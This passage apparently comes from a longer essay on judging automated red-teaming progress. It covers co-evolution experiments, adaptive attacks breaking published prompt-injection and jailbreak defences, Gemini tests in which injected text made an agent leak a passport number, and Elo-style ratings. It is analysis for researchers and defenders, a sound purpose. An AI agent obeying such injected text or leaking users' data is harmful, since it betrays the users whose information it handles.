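Nolfi and Floreano's robot experiments illustrate these distinctions. They simulated two Kheperas, which are small wheeled robots, as predator and prey in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could move twice as fast, but its only sensors were infrared, with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres. The predator won if it touched the prey within the time limit, which was at most 50 seconds on the physical robots. Otherwise, the prey won.

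Each side had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. Every robot faced ten opponents, the champions of the previous ten generations, and the 20 most successful robots each left five offspring. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times. Averaged over the ten runs, scores in the master tournament didn't rise. Individual runs had periods of improvement followed by sudden drops.

Nolfi and Floreano found that the robots kept returning to the same few strategies. Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still beside a wall. The prey then started running, and the predators were too slow to catch them. Next, the predators stopped chasing and waited for the prey to come close. Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited, so the prey went back to the walls, and chasing worked again. In the best run of the experiment, the prey started running at generation 21, stopped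 15 generations later, and started again at generations 58 and 98.

The master tournament for that run is an irregular patchwork, much like those Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature and call "tartan". Such a plot is weak evidence of cycling. They showed this by repeating their rock-paper-scissors experiment with more complicated players, small programs that chose each move in response to the opponent's last one. Most mutations either left a player's behaviour unchanged or altered it drastically, so the populations kept one strategy for several generations and then jumped to another. The players were still cycling, but the plot was tartan instead of the regular bands of the simpler game.

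Cartlidge and Bullock then turned selection off, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing regardless of its score. The strategies could only drift at random, yet the plot still showed a tartan pattern. A block of even shading means that neither champion's play changed much for a while, and its edge means that one of them then changed. The plot doesn't show whether that change was a response to the opponent or an accident. Drift can also bring back an old strategy, which looks like part of a cycle.

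Selection and drift could be told apart by the players' strategies. Under selection, whenever one population's champion played mostly rock, the other's went on to play mostly paper. Under drift, one population's strategy didn't help predict the other's. Nolfi and Floreano's case for cycling is stronger than their plot alone would make it, because they described the strategies and explained why each one beat the last. Someone who suspects a red-teaming system of cycling would likewise need to read the attacks and check whether old kinds return once the defender has stopped resisting them.

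### Training against an archive

Nolfi and Floreano tried to break the cycle with the hall of fame, a method that Rosin and Belew had proposed. The program saved the champion of every generation in an archive. Each robot then faced ten opponents drawn at random from the whole archive instead of the last ten champions, with everything else unchanged.

The robots now tended to refine a strategy instead of abandoning it, and their scores in the master tournament rose steadily to near the maximum. Nolfi and Floreano then took the best predator and the best prey from each of the ten runs with the archive and the ten without, and played the two groups against each other. The robots trained with the archive did better, but by much less than the master tournaments had suggested.

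In the next experiment, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera too, with a 240-degree view. The prey could now see a predator coming and improve how they escaped, instead of having to change strategy altogether. Both sides improved over the generations even without the archive. With the archive, scores in the master tournament rose further, particularly for the prey. But robots trained without the archive tended to beat those trained with it.

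Nolfi and Floreano report which opponents each group found easier. If we rearrange their results to compare the groups against the same opponents, we can see which training method produced the more successful robots.

| Robots tested | Opponents | More successful, prey without camera | More successful, prey with camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | Prey trained without archive | Archive | No archive |
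| Predators | Prey trained with archive | Archive | No archive |
| Prey | Predators trained without archive | Archive | No archive |
| Prey | Predators trained with archive | Archive | Archive |

The archive helped in all four comparisons when the prey had no camera, but in only one when the prey had a camera. The archive had made the prey better at escaping the kind of predator the archive produced, and worse at escaping the other kind.

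These are tendencies, and Nolfi and Floreano note that results varied a lot from run to run. Ten runs are too few to say how harmful the archive was. But even a tie would have cast doubt on the master tournament, which had favoured the archive. Each run's tournament uses only the champions of that run, so comparing scores from two runs is like comparing marks from two different exams.

### Why the archive can mislead

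A program overfits when it improves on its training examples but stays the same or gets worse on new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain the result as overfitting. Champions from a single run come in a limited number of kinds, and robots that train on them can end up with strategies that work against those kinds and fail against others. Their account of the 1998 experiments leaves out the condition in which the archive helped.

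The master tournament can't detect this because most of its opponents are the ones the archive supplied for training, which makes it close to a test on the training examples. Robots trained without the archive have a harder test in one respect, since they face many old opponents that they are no longer selected to beat.

Random draws from a growing archive also weaken the influence of current opponents. By generation 100, only about one of a robot's ten opponents came from the last ten generations, compared with all ten when there was no archive. A new prey strategy that defeated every predator would hardly affect the predators' scores at first. Old champions never adapt either, so the contest gradually becomes practice against a fixed set of problems, which Miconi calls "ossification".

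The archive's benefit therefore depends on what would happen without it. When the prey had no camera, the robots fell into a cycle without the archive, and adding it kept them from losing what they had gained. When the prey had a camera, the robots improved even without the archive, and adding it removed some of the pressure to improve.

Nolfi and Floreano had another reason to doubt that their robots were good in general. They took the best robots from these experiments and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. The new opponents always reached nearly perfect scores, even against robots that had been doing steadily better against past opponents. Each champion had some weakness that a simple specialist could exploit. In a more complicated arena with 13 obstacles, however, new predators caught the champion prey less than 15 per cent of the time in 8 cases out of 10. The prey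 may still have had a weakness. Nolfi and Floreano explain that the first predators almost never caught anything, so selection could not favour the more promising ones.

### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi set out to show that co-evolution can produce global progress, even though the experiments above might suggest it can't. Their method, the generalist algorithm, doesn't use an archive. Each side has 80 robots. Ten of them evolve against ten selected opponents for 100 generations. The program then ranks the ten evolved robots along with the original 80 by how well they do against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. A robot that has learned to beat its ten training opponents by getting worse against the other 70 is likely to be dropped.

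Simione and Nolfi ran the experiment five times, for 150,000 generations each. Predators scored higher the sooner they caught the prey, and the prey's score was one minus the predators'. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey from the same generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and about 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Converted to predators' scores, these results fill three corners of a cross-time table.

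| | Prey, generation 10,000 | Prey, generation 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, generation 10,000 | | about 0.10 |
| Predators, generation 150,000 | about 0.60 | about 0.25 |

The bottom row shows that the prey had become harder to catch. The right-hand column is evidence that the predators improved, since early predators scored about 0.10 against the final prey and the last predators scored about 0.25.

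The right-hand column is also the more demanding test, because the early predators had never met the final prey. Simione and Nolfi repeated this test with robots saved every 10,000 generations. Against the final prey, predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000. Later predators also beat those from generation 30,000, but none did significantly better than those from generation 40,000. Gains lasted longer for prey, and prey from generation 120,000 did significantly better than prey from generation 70,000. With only five runs, the test could easily have missed smaller improvements.

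The plain algorithm evolved all 80 robots against all 80 opponents. The robots kept adapting to their current opponents, but Simione and Nolfi found no historical or global progress after 150,000 generations. Robots did no better against ancient opponents than against recent ones, no matter how old the ancient ones were. A version of the new method that kept the filter but used simpler rules for choosing opponents and ranking robots did make progress, so the filter seems to account for most of the difference between the new method and the plain algorithm.

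This result counters the claim that co-evolution always ends in cycles. It gives less support to the assumption that a long contest must have made both sides stronger, since the plain algorithm ran for just as long and made no progress. The final prey, though new to the early predators, still came from the same run.

### Opponents from independent runs

Miconi and Channon recommend taking the opponents from a different run, a procedure they call cross-validation. Two separate runs each have their own attackers and defenders. After both finish, the attackers from the first face the defenders from the second, so neither group has influenced the other's training. If the newer attackers still do better than the older ones, their improvement extends beyond the defenders they trained against.

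Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, used this idea to compare four training methods on simulated predators and prey. They ran each method ten times, with the same amount of computation for every run. Three methods used archives. The first drew opponents from a single archive of past champions, the second limited its archive to 25,000 opponents and removed the weaker ones, and the third let ten separate populations contribute to a shared archive. The fourth method was a version of the generalist algorithm.

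At the end, the best predator from each of the 40 runs faced the best prey from every run, so 39 of its 40 opponents came from other runs.

| Training method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Single archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive with weak opponents removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist, no archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

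The generalist robots did significantly better than all the others. Robots trained against past champions from the shared archive also did significantly better than those trained against past champions from a single population. This fits the overfitting explanation, because the shared archive drew a wider variety of champions from ten populations.

All four methods led to global progress in the long run, according to Nolfi and Pagliuca, but only the generalist algorithm improved the robots in every phase. The other three had setbacks along the way. So training against an archive doesn't necessarily prevent global progress, and an attacker trained this way may well have become better in general. However, the comparison doesn't overturn the 1998 result, because it had no group that trained only against recent opponents. It also covers only one task in one simulated arena, so the same ranking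 may not hold for language models.

Even the best robots had surprising weaknesses. Two of the generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against all but one of the 30 prey champions from the other methods. Another, also effective against most opponents, spun on the spot without catching a prey that moved back and forth. A robot can have a high average over 40 opponents and still lose every time to one of them, which matters a lot if a real adversary gets to choose the opponent.

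For an automated red-teaming system, cross-validation would mean training a second attacker and defender separately, then testing early and late attackers from the first run on defenders from the second. This would avoid the problem with GPT-Red's checkpoint table, where even the later defenders were related to those used in training. But if both runs began with the same language model, their defenders could share that model's weaknesses, and an attacker that had learned to exploit them would look more general than it was.

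## The view that it shows the advantage of moving last

People who test defences for a living are rarely surprised when a new attacker beats an old defender. They attribute the result mainly to the attacker moving last, since it has had time to study a defender that can no longer respond. One narrow trick may be enough to beat such a defender, so the win is weak evidence that the attacker would do well against others.

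By the same reasoning, they say, a defence that has faced only attacks older than itself has passed a very easy test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.5 on known prompt injections planted in connected services such as email. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, that was the only kind of prompt injection test in the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April. By July, GPT-Red was breaking GPT-5.5 reliably.

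### Why moving last helps

Let S(a,d) now stand for the success rate of attack a against defence d. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can pick whichever attack works best on that defence. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can pick whichever defence works best against that attack. When both sides choose as well as they can, the two success rates satisfy

max_a min_d S(a,d) ≤ min_d max_a S(a,d)

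The left side is the attacker's success rate when it commits first, and the right side is its rate when it moves last. To see why the left side can never be higher than the right, let a* be the best attack to commit to and d* the best defence to commit to. The left side is the worst result a* can get, so it can't be higher than S(a*,d*). The right side is the best result any attack can get against d*, so it can't be lower than S(a*,d*).

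In rock-paper-scissors, a player scores 0 when moving first and 1 when moving last, after seeing the opponent's choice. Moving last helps an attacker only when different defences call for different attacks. If one attack worked best against every defence, the attacker would do just as well moving first.

This suggests a fourth hypothetical history, alongside cumulative improvement, the weak old defender and the cycle. In it, each new attacker or defender learns a specific answer to every earlier opponent, but neither side gets any better against unfamiliar opponents.

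| Last mover wins | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The newest attacker again beats the oldest defender 88 per cent of the time. This history is harder to detect than the weak old defender or the cycle, because the success rate never decreases down a column and the attackers' averages rise from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75. In Miconi's terms, the attackers have made historical progress, but a fourth defender trained elsewhere would stop all three equally often.

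The table differs from cumulative improvement in column 3, where attackers 1 and 2, which both came before the defender, each score 0.12. With cumulative improvement, attacker 1 scores 0.12 and attacker 2 scores 0.27. Comparing two attackers on a defender newer than both therefore helps distinguish the two explanations. In GPT-Red's checkpoint table, later attackers nearly always did better in these cells too, which counts against moving last as the whole explanation in that small experiment. Moving last could still explain the finished GPT-Red's wins against OpenAI's past models.

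### The lesson from image classifiers

The argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers published many defences for image classifiers and reported that they worked. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite the 2018 and 2020 papers as part of a long pattern in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from top conferences.

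Some of the broken defences had only made attacks harder to find. An automated attack on a classifier usually follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the model's weak spots, so the standard attack fails but another search method still finds them.

Developers had more success when they generated new attacks throughout training, optimising each one against the current version of the model. This gave real robustness to the kinds of attack they used, whereas training on a fixed set of attacks did not. OpenAI's self-play applies a similar idea to language models.

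Nasr and colleagues think researchers forgot much of this when they moved on to language models. Many now test a defence against a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier model. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little compute and don't adapt it to the defence.

### Twelve defences tested again

To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model produce something harmful. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

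| How the defence works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case tested, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Adds a separate model that filters out attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

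(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker wanted it to do instead of the user's.)

The team had four kinds of attacker: a language model they trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that used a language model to revise earlier attempts, a gradient-based program, and people. For each defence, they used the attackers they thought would work. They gave the trained attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Automated attackers sometimes found ways to score well without breaking the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

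More detailed results come from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The team compared the benchmark's own fixed attack with the search program on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The results for two of the four models follow.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
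|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Testing a defence with an old attack can be very misleading. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so anyone who added one of these defences to the model and ran the standard test would have measured perfect security and learned nothing about the defence.

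The first row also shows that adapting to a defence explains only part of the gap between the two attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search did 70 points better than the fixed attack. It could make up to 800 queries for each case and needed only one success, though half of the cases it broke took 13 queries or fewer. So the gap reflects better attack-writing and many more tries, as well as whatever the search learned about its target. The MELON results isolate the effect of knowing about a defence more cleanly. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when given no information about MELON, and 95 per cent when given full details of how it worked.

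Some defences did make attacks harder. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection. The search broke it in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for the original model, but the median number of queries in successful cases rose from 14 to 37. PIGuard did more to stop attacks, but adding it cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

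These results support the critics' view of old defences more than their view of attackers. Nasr and colleagues showed convincingly that surviving old attacks is poor evidence of security. But their search program broke several quite different defences on four models without much tuning, so its way of finding attacks had a kind of generality, even though the individual attacks may have been narrow. Moving last gave the program the chance to look for a weakness, but it also had to search well enough to find one.

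### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would read during its task, and could watch what the agent did in response. They beat every challenge, although they didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place.

People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of model, defence and task. As a group, the people broke all 29, while the search broke 69 per cent. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try the same case while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

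The contest also measured the share of submissions that succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1 per cent succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. MELON therefore did well by this measure, even though it failed the test of whether anybody could break it. But differences between these rates may not be due to the defence alone. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

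### What Google learned from Gemini

The clearest demonstration of the advantage of moving last comes from Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on attacks that had worked against an earlier version, then tested it twice.

They first took attacks that had been used on Gemini 2.0 and tried them on Gemini 2.5. On a set of 1,799 prompts, the success rate fell from 92 per cent to 18 per cent. Then they had three automated methods, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. Each method had to find one piece of text that would make Gemini send out a user's passport number, and its success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which its best text worked.

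| Task and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

This is a much fairer way to compare two defenders, because each one faces attacks made for it. Gemini 2.5 did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 47 points, so the training helped, but it didn't make the model nearly as secure as the 18 per cent suggested. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated its robustness if they had stopped after the replay.

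The jump from 18 to 94.6 per cent exaggerates the effect of moving last. The replay covered several tools and kinds of private data, but the 94.6 per cent is the worst of six results. Gemini 2.5 had trained on attacks involving email but not the calendar. TAP did far better on the calendar task, so the unfamiliar tool may have contributed to the jump as well as the new attack.

In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tested each attack method in two ways. They either developed the attack with the defence in place, or developed it against the undefended model and replayed it. Attacks developed against the defence did at least as well in 16 of 24 combinations, and replayed attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attack program poor feedback while remaining weak, as some image defences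 had done. The inequality above assumes that whoever moves last finds the best reply, but real attack programs often don't. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because the search was poor rather than because the defence was strong, which is a good reason to run old attacks as well as new ones.

Nor does the attacker always win by moving last. One of the eight defences was a warning at the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information. When Shi and colleagues added it to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success on the calendar task fell from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. (The warning could also get in the way when a user really does want to share something private.)

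### When the defender moves last

The same argument applies when yesterday's attacker fails against today's defender. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. OpenAI also reran its replica of the public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red's success rate there was 3.77 per cent against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent against the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

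GPT-5.6 had the advantage of training against GPT-Red, which had no chance to train against GPT-5.6, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker trained to beat it. It is still better evidence than Google's replay of old attacks, because GPT-Red attacked live, even though its underlying skills were fixed.

The low percentages also depend on OpenAI's choice to divide successful attacks by queries to the defender. GPT-Red's 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 in the same kind of contest was a share of scenarios. If every query had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of working, 48 queries per scenario would break about 84 per cent of scenarios, since 1 − 0.9623^48 is about 0.84. Real successes probably cluster in the easier scenarios, so more queries would be needed. GPT-5.6 is very likely the more robust of the two models, but comparing 84 with 3.77 makes the improvement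 look larger than anyone can infer from those numbers.

GPT-5.6 did much worse in other tests that Wallace and colleagues report. On attacks, datasets and domains that OpenAI kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of attacks, so these attacks succeeded at least 200 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections. The results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things.

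| Result for GPT-5.6 | Who made the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of direct attacks succeed | GPT-Red, live | The environments | How often a familiar attacker's attempts work when it attacks through chat |
| 3.77% of indirect attacks succeed | GPT-Red, live | The scenarios | How often a familiar attacker's attempts work on an agent |
| Just over 50% to 89% resisted | Mostly GPT-Red, stored | Strong attacks, datasets or a whole domain | How far training carries over to difficult cases |
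| 100% resisted | People in the 2025 contest, stored | The source of the attacks | Whether old human attacks still work |

Much of the difference comes from how the attacks were selected. GPT-Red's live attempts include failures and early probes, while OpenAI built the held-out sets from attacks that had succeeded before. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 attacks, one of which always works while the rest never do. Its average success rate is 0.1 per cent, but the rate on a test set containing only the working attack would be 100 per cent.

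### Training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones

In one held-out test with an unusually demanding split, OpenAI tried each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times on a defender and ranked them by how often they succeeded. It trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. If four attacks succeeded 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, for example, the model would train on the first two and face the last two in the test.

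A random split would have been easier, because attacks of every strength would appear in training. Here the model could do well only if what it learned from weaker attacks also helped against stronger ones. By the end of training it resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, including this one, so at least some of what it learned carried over. This is much better evidence of robustness than a low failure rate on attacks like those in training.

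But both halves of the split came from the same attacker, so they may share wording or tricks that a model can learn to recognise. The ranking also depends on the defender OpenAI used to make it, so an attack ranked as weak might be strong against GPT-5.6, or the reverse. The split tests whether GPT-5.6 can resist harder attacks from a familiar attacker, but not whether it can resist a new one.

OpenAI held out one dataset for each kind of task, such as web search, and all of its agentic coding tasks. These tests pose a different difficulty, which is recognising attacks in unfamiliar work. Google's calendar result suggests this matters, because an attack method that had become much less effective on email remained nearly as effective as before on a tool outside the training data.

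### A trend in exposure

OpenAI also reports that each new GPT version resists GPT-Red better than the last. Part of that trend reflects the models' increasing exposure to related attackers, because OpenAI had been training them on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ on which). GPT-Red's success rate would fall even if the models had learned to resist only GPT-Red and its precursors.

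OpenAI has acknowledged a similar bias in a later test. It tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks from attackers that had been trying to break earlier models. OpenAI notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were to be expected because the attackers had targeted those models.

Another problem with scores on known attacks is that they stop rising. On prompt injections in connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.998. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August versions of the model, gives 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.998 for the much older GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI has since dropped the test. Scores had more room to rise on a harder set covering search and other tools, where they went from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

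Jailbreaks offer a way to check whether GPT-5.6 became more robust in general. When OpenAI tested it with attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns of conversation, it did about as well as GPT-5.5, despite its large gain against prompt injection. We would expect this if models become robust to the kinds of attack they were exposed to, since GPT-Red had practised mostly on prompt injection. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging, because it improved on the same kind of test against attackers that OpenAI says were quite different from those used in training.

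### What real attackers can afford

Developers can reasonably reply to the critics that few real attackers have such generous access. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they say they aren't studying how hard a defence is to break. An outsider may have to work without a copy of the system, with a limited number of attempts, and under monitoring that could catch them. Under those conditions, a defence that multiplies the number of attempts needed is worth having even if a patient attacker would eventually get through.

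Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was much more vulnerable when attackers could try repeatedly. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure was much lower, so some cases resisted repeated attacks. A limit of one or two attempts would have stopped most of the attacks that eventually succeeded.

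The cost of a search matters less if the attacker can reuse the result. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on each highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each attack was a single text that worked across many conversations, so an attacker could practise on their own account and then send the text to thousands of people. Each victim would see only one attempt, so limits on queries help only if they also apply while the attacker is practising.

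Developers also put safeguards around their models. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded without these safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For the later Opus 5, the rate in the browser fell from 3.7 per cent to zero when Anthropic turned on a scanner for incoming text and a second check that blocks dangerous actions, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI ran its replicated contest without such safeguards, so GPT-Red's success rates there are probably higher than a real attacker would get against a finished product. The safeguards may be less effective if attackers can optimise against them too. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks got past several filters even when the team combined them.

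The developers also argue that robustness rose on attacks written by people. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 contest dataset, after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake. This eases the worry about exposure, because the attacks didn't come from GPT-Red or its relatives. But GPT-5.6 still moved last, since the contestants wrote those attacks for models that existed in 2025 and nobody had the chance to revise them after GPT-5.6 appeared.

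### Fresh attacks from outside

A test that addresses both worries needs new attackers from outside the developer to attack the current model. TechRepublic noted in August that the figures for GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's own evaluation and that independent testing was still needed. OpenAI then worked with Gray Swan on external tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection.

Anthropic has published results for some of its recent models on an outside benchmark, Gray Swan's test of prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 2.8 per cent against Fable 5, The Decoder reported. These rates are far below the 33.6 per cent success rate against Opus 4.5 with only ten attempts, although the attacks may have changed between the two tests. If the attacks were the same, the newer models also had the advantage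 of coming after them.

Public contests come closer to giving the attacker the last move, since people can try new ideas on the models being tested. Gray Swan has run them since September 2024. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models of that time within about a day. He says that models have become substantially more robust since then.

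That history follows the diagonal of the cross-time table, because both the contestants and the models have changed. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Fewer successful attacks could therefore mean stronger models, a smaller group of capable attackers, or both. Gray Swan's newest contest, which began in October 2026, offered $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents and added new scenarios every week until early November. If its best entries were run on models from both 2024 and 2026, and the same contestants could adapt their attacks to each, the results would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

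## Whether strength lies on a single scale

People who disagree about what a win over an old model shows often disagree about what strength is. If one number describes each attacker and another describes each defender, an attacker that beats a robust model will also beat every weaker one, so we can learn a lot from a few wins over well-chosen models. Builders of self-play systems tend to think this way. If there are cycles, as researchers on co-evolution warn, no such numbers exist, and beating a strong defender doesn't guarantee beating a weak one. Critics of how developers test defences add that an attacker might be able to beat one defender but fail against most others.

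The best evidence comes from game-playing programs, because researchers can play saved versions against each other thousands of times and the rules decide who won. Successive versions of a broadly trained program can fall close to a single scale. But a program trained to beat one opponent can fit a single scale so poorly that it defeats a superhuman program and loses to an amateur.

### Ratings for attackers and defenders

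The model introduced earlier, in which only the gap between the attacker's strength x and the defender's strength y matters, is easiest to check in terms of odds. An attacker that succeeds with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the model sets the natural logarithm of those odds equal to the gap:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = x − y

Chess players know this model as the Elo rating system, which uses a smaller unit. In the formula given in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), a lead of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

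Here are the invented tables for cumulative improvement and the cycle again, with each success rate converted to log-odds and rounded.

| Cumulative improvement | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Attacker 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

| Cycle | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
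| Attacker 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The first table fits the model exactly, with each side gaining one unit, or 174 Elo points, at each date. In the cycle, every row and column adds up to zero, so the best fit gives all six players the same rating and predicts a 50 per cent success rate everywhere. That prediction is wrong by 38 percentage points in six of the nine cells.

If strength lies on a single scale, the difference in log-odds between two attackers must be the same against every defender. This can be checked quickly, without fitting any ratings. With cumulative improvement, attacker 3 is two units ahead of attacker 1 against every defender. In the cycle, it is two units ahead against defenders 1 and 3 but four units behind against defender 2. The test needs at least two attackers and two defenders. A developer who reports only that the newest attacker beat the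 oldest defender has one number, which some pair of ratings will always fit.

A good fit to a single scale doesn't show that anybody improved, either. The invented history with a weak old defender fits one perfectly, with three equal attackers and a first defender two units weaker than the others.

The small table for search agents in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* also fits a single scale. Predicting each cell from its row and column averages gives a largest error of about 2 percentage points, well within the sampling error. But the attackers in that experiment differed so little that a mild cycle would have fitted as well.

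### The transitive part and the cyclic part

Real results usually lie between the two invented tables. Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split any set of results into a part that ratings explain and a part that they don't. When all players compete with one another, each player's rating is its average log-odds of winning against everybody. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) restates a theorem that every set of results has exactly one such split.

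The cyclic part is zero if, for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. In the invented tables, the attacker and defender of the same date are evenly matched, so we can treat each date as one player. The sum is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 for cumulative improvement and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for the cycle.

A similar split works when attackers face only defenders. Balduzzi and colleagues describe it for programs tested on a set of tasks, where the transitive part is the program's average skill minus the task's average difficulty. For red teaming, we can treat attackers as the programs and defenders as the tasks.

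They tried the first version on seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle. One AlphaGo variant relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on its policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first player | Predicted from ratings | Predicted with a cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
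| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

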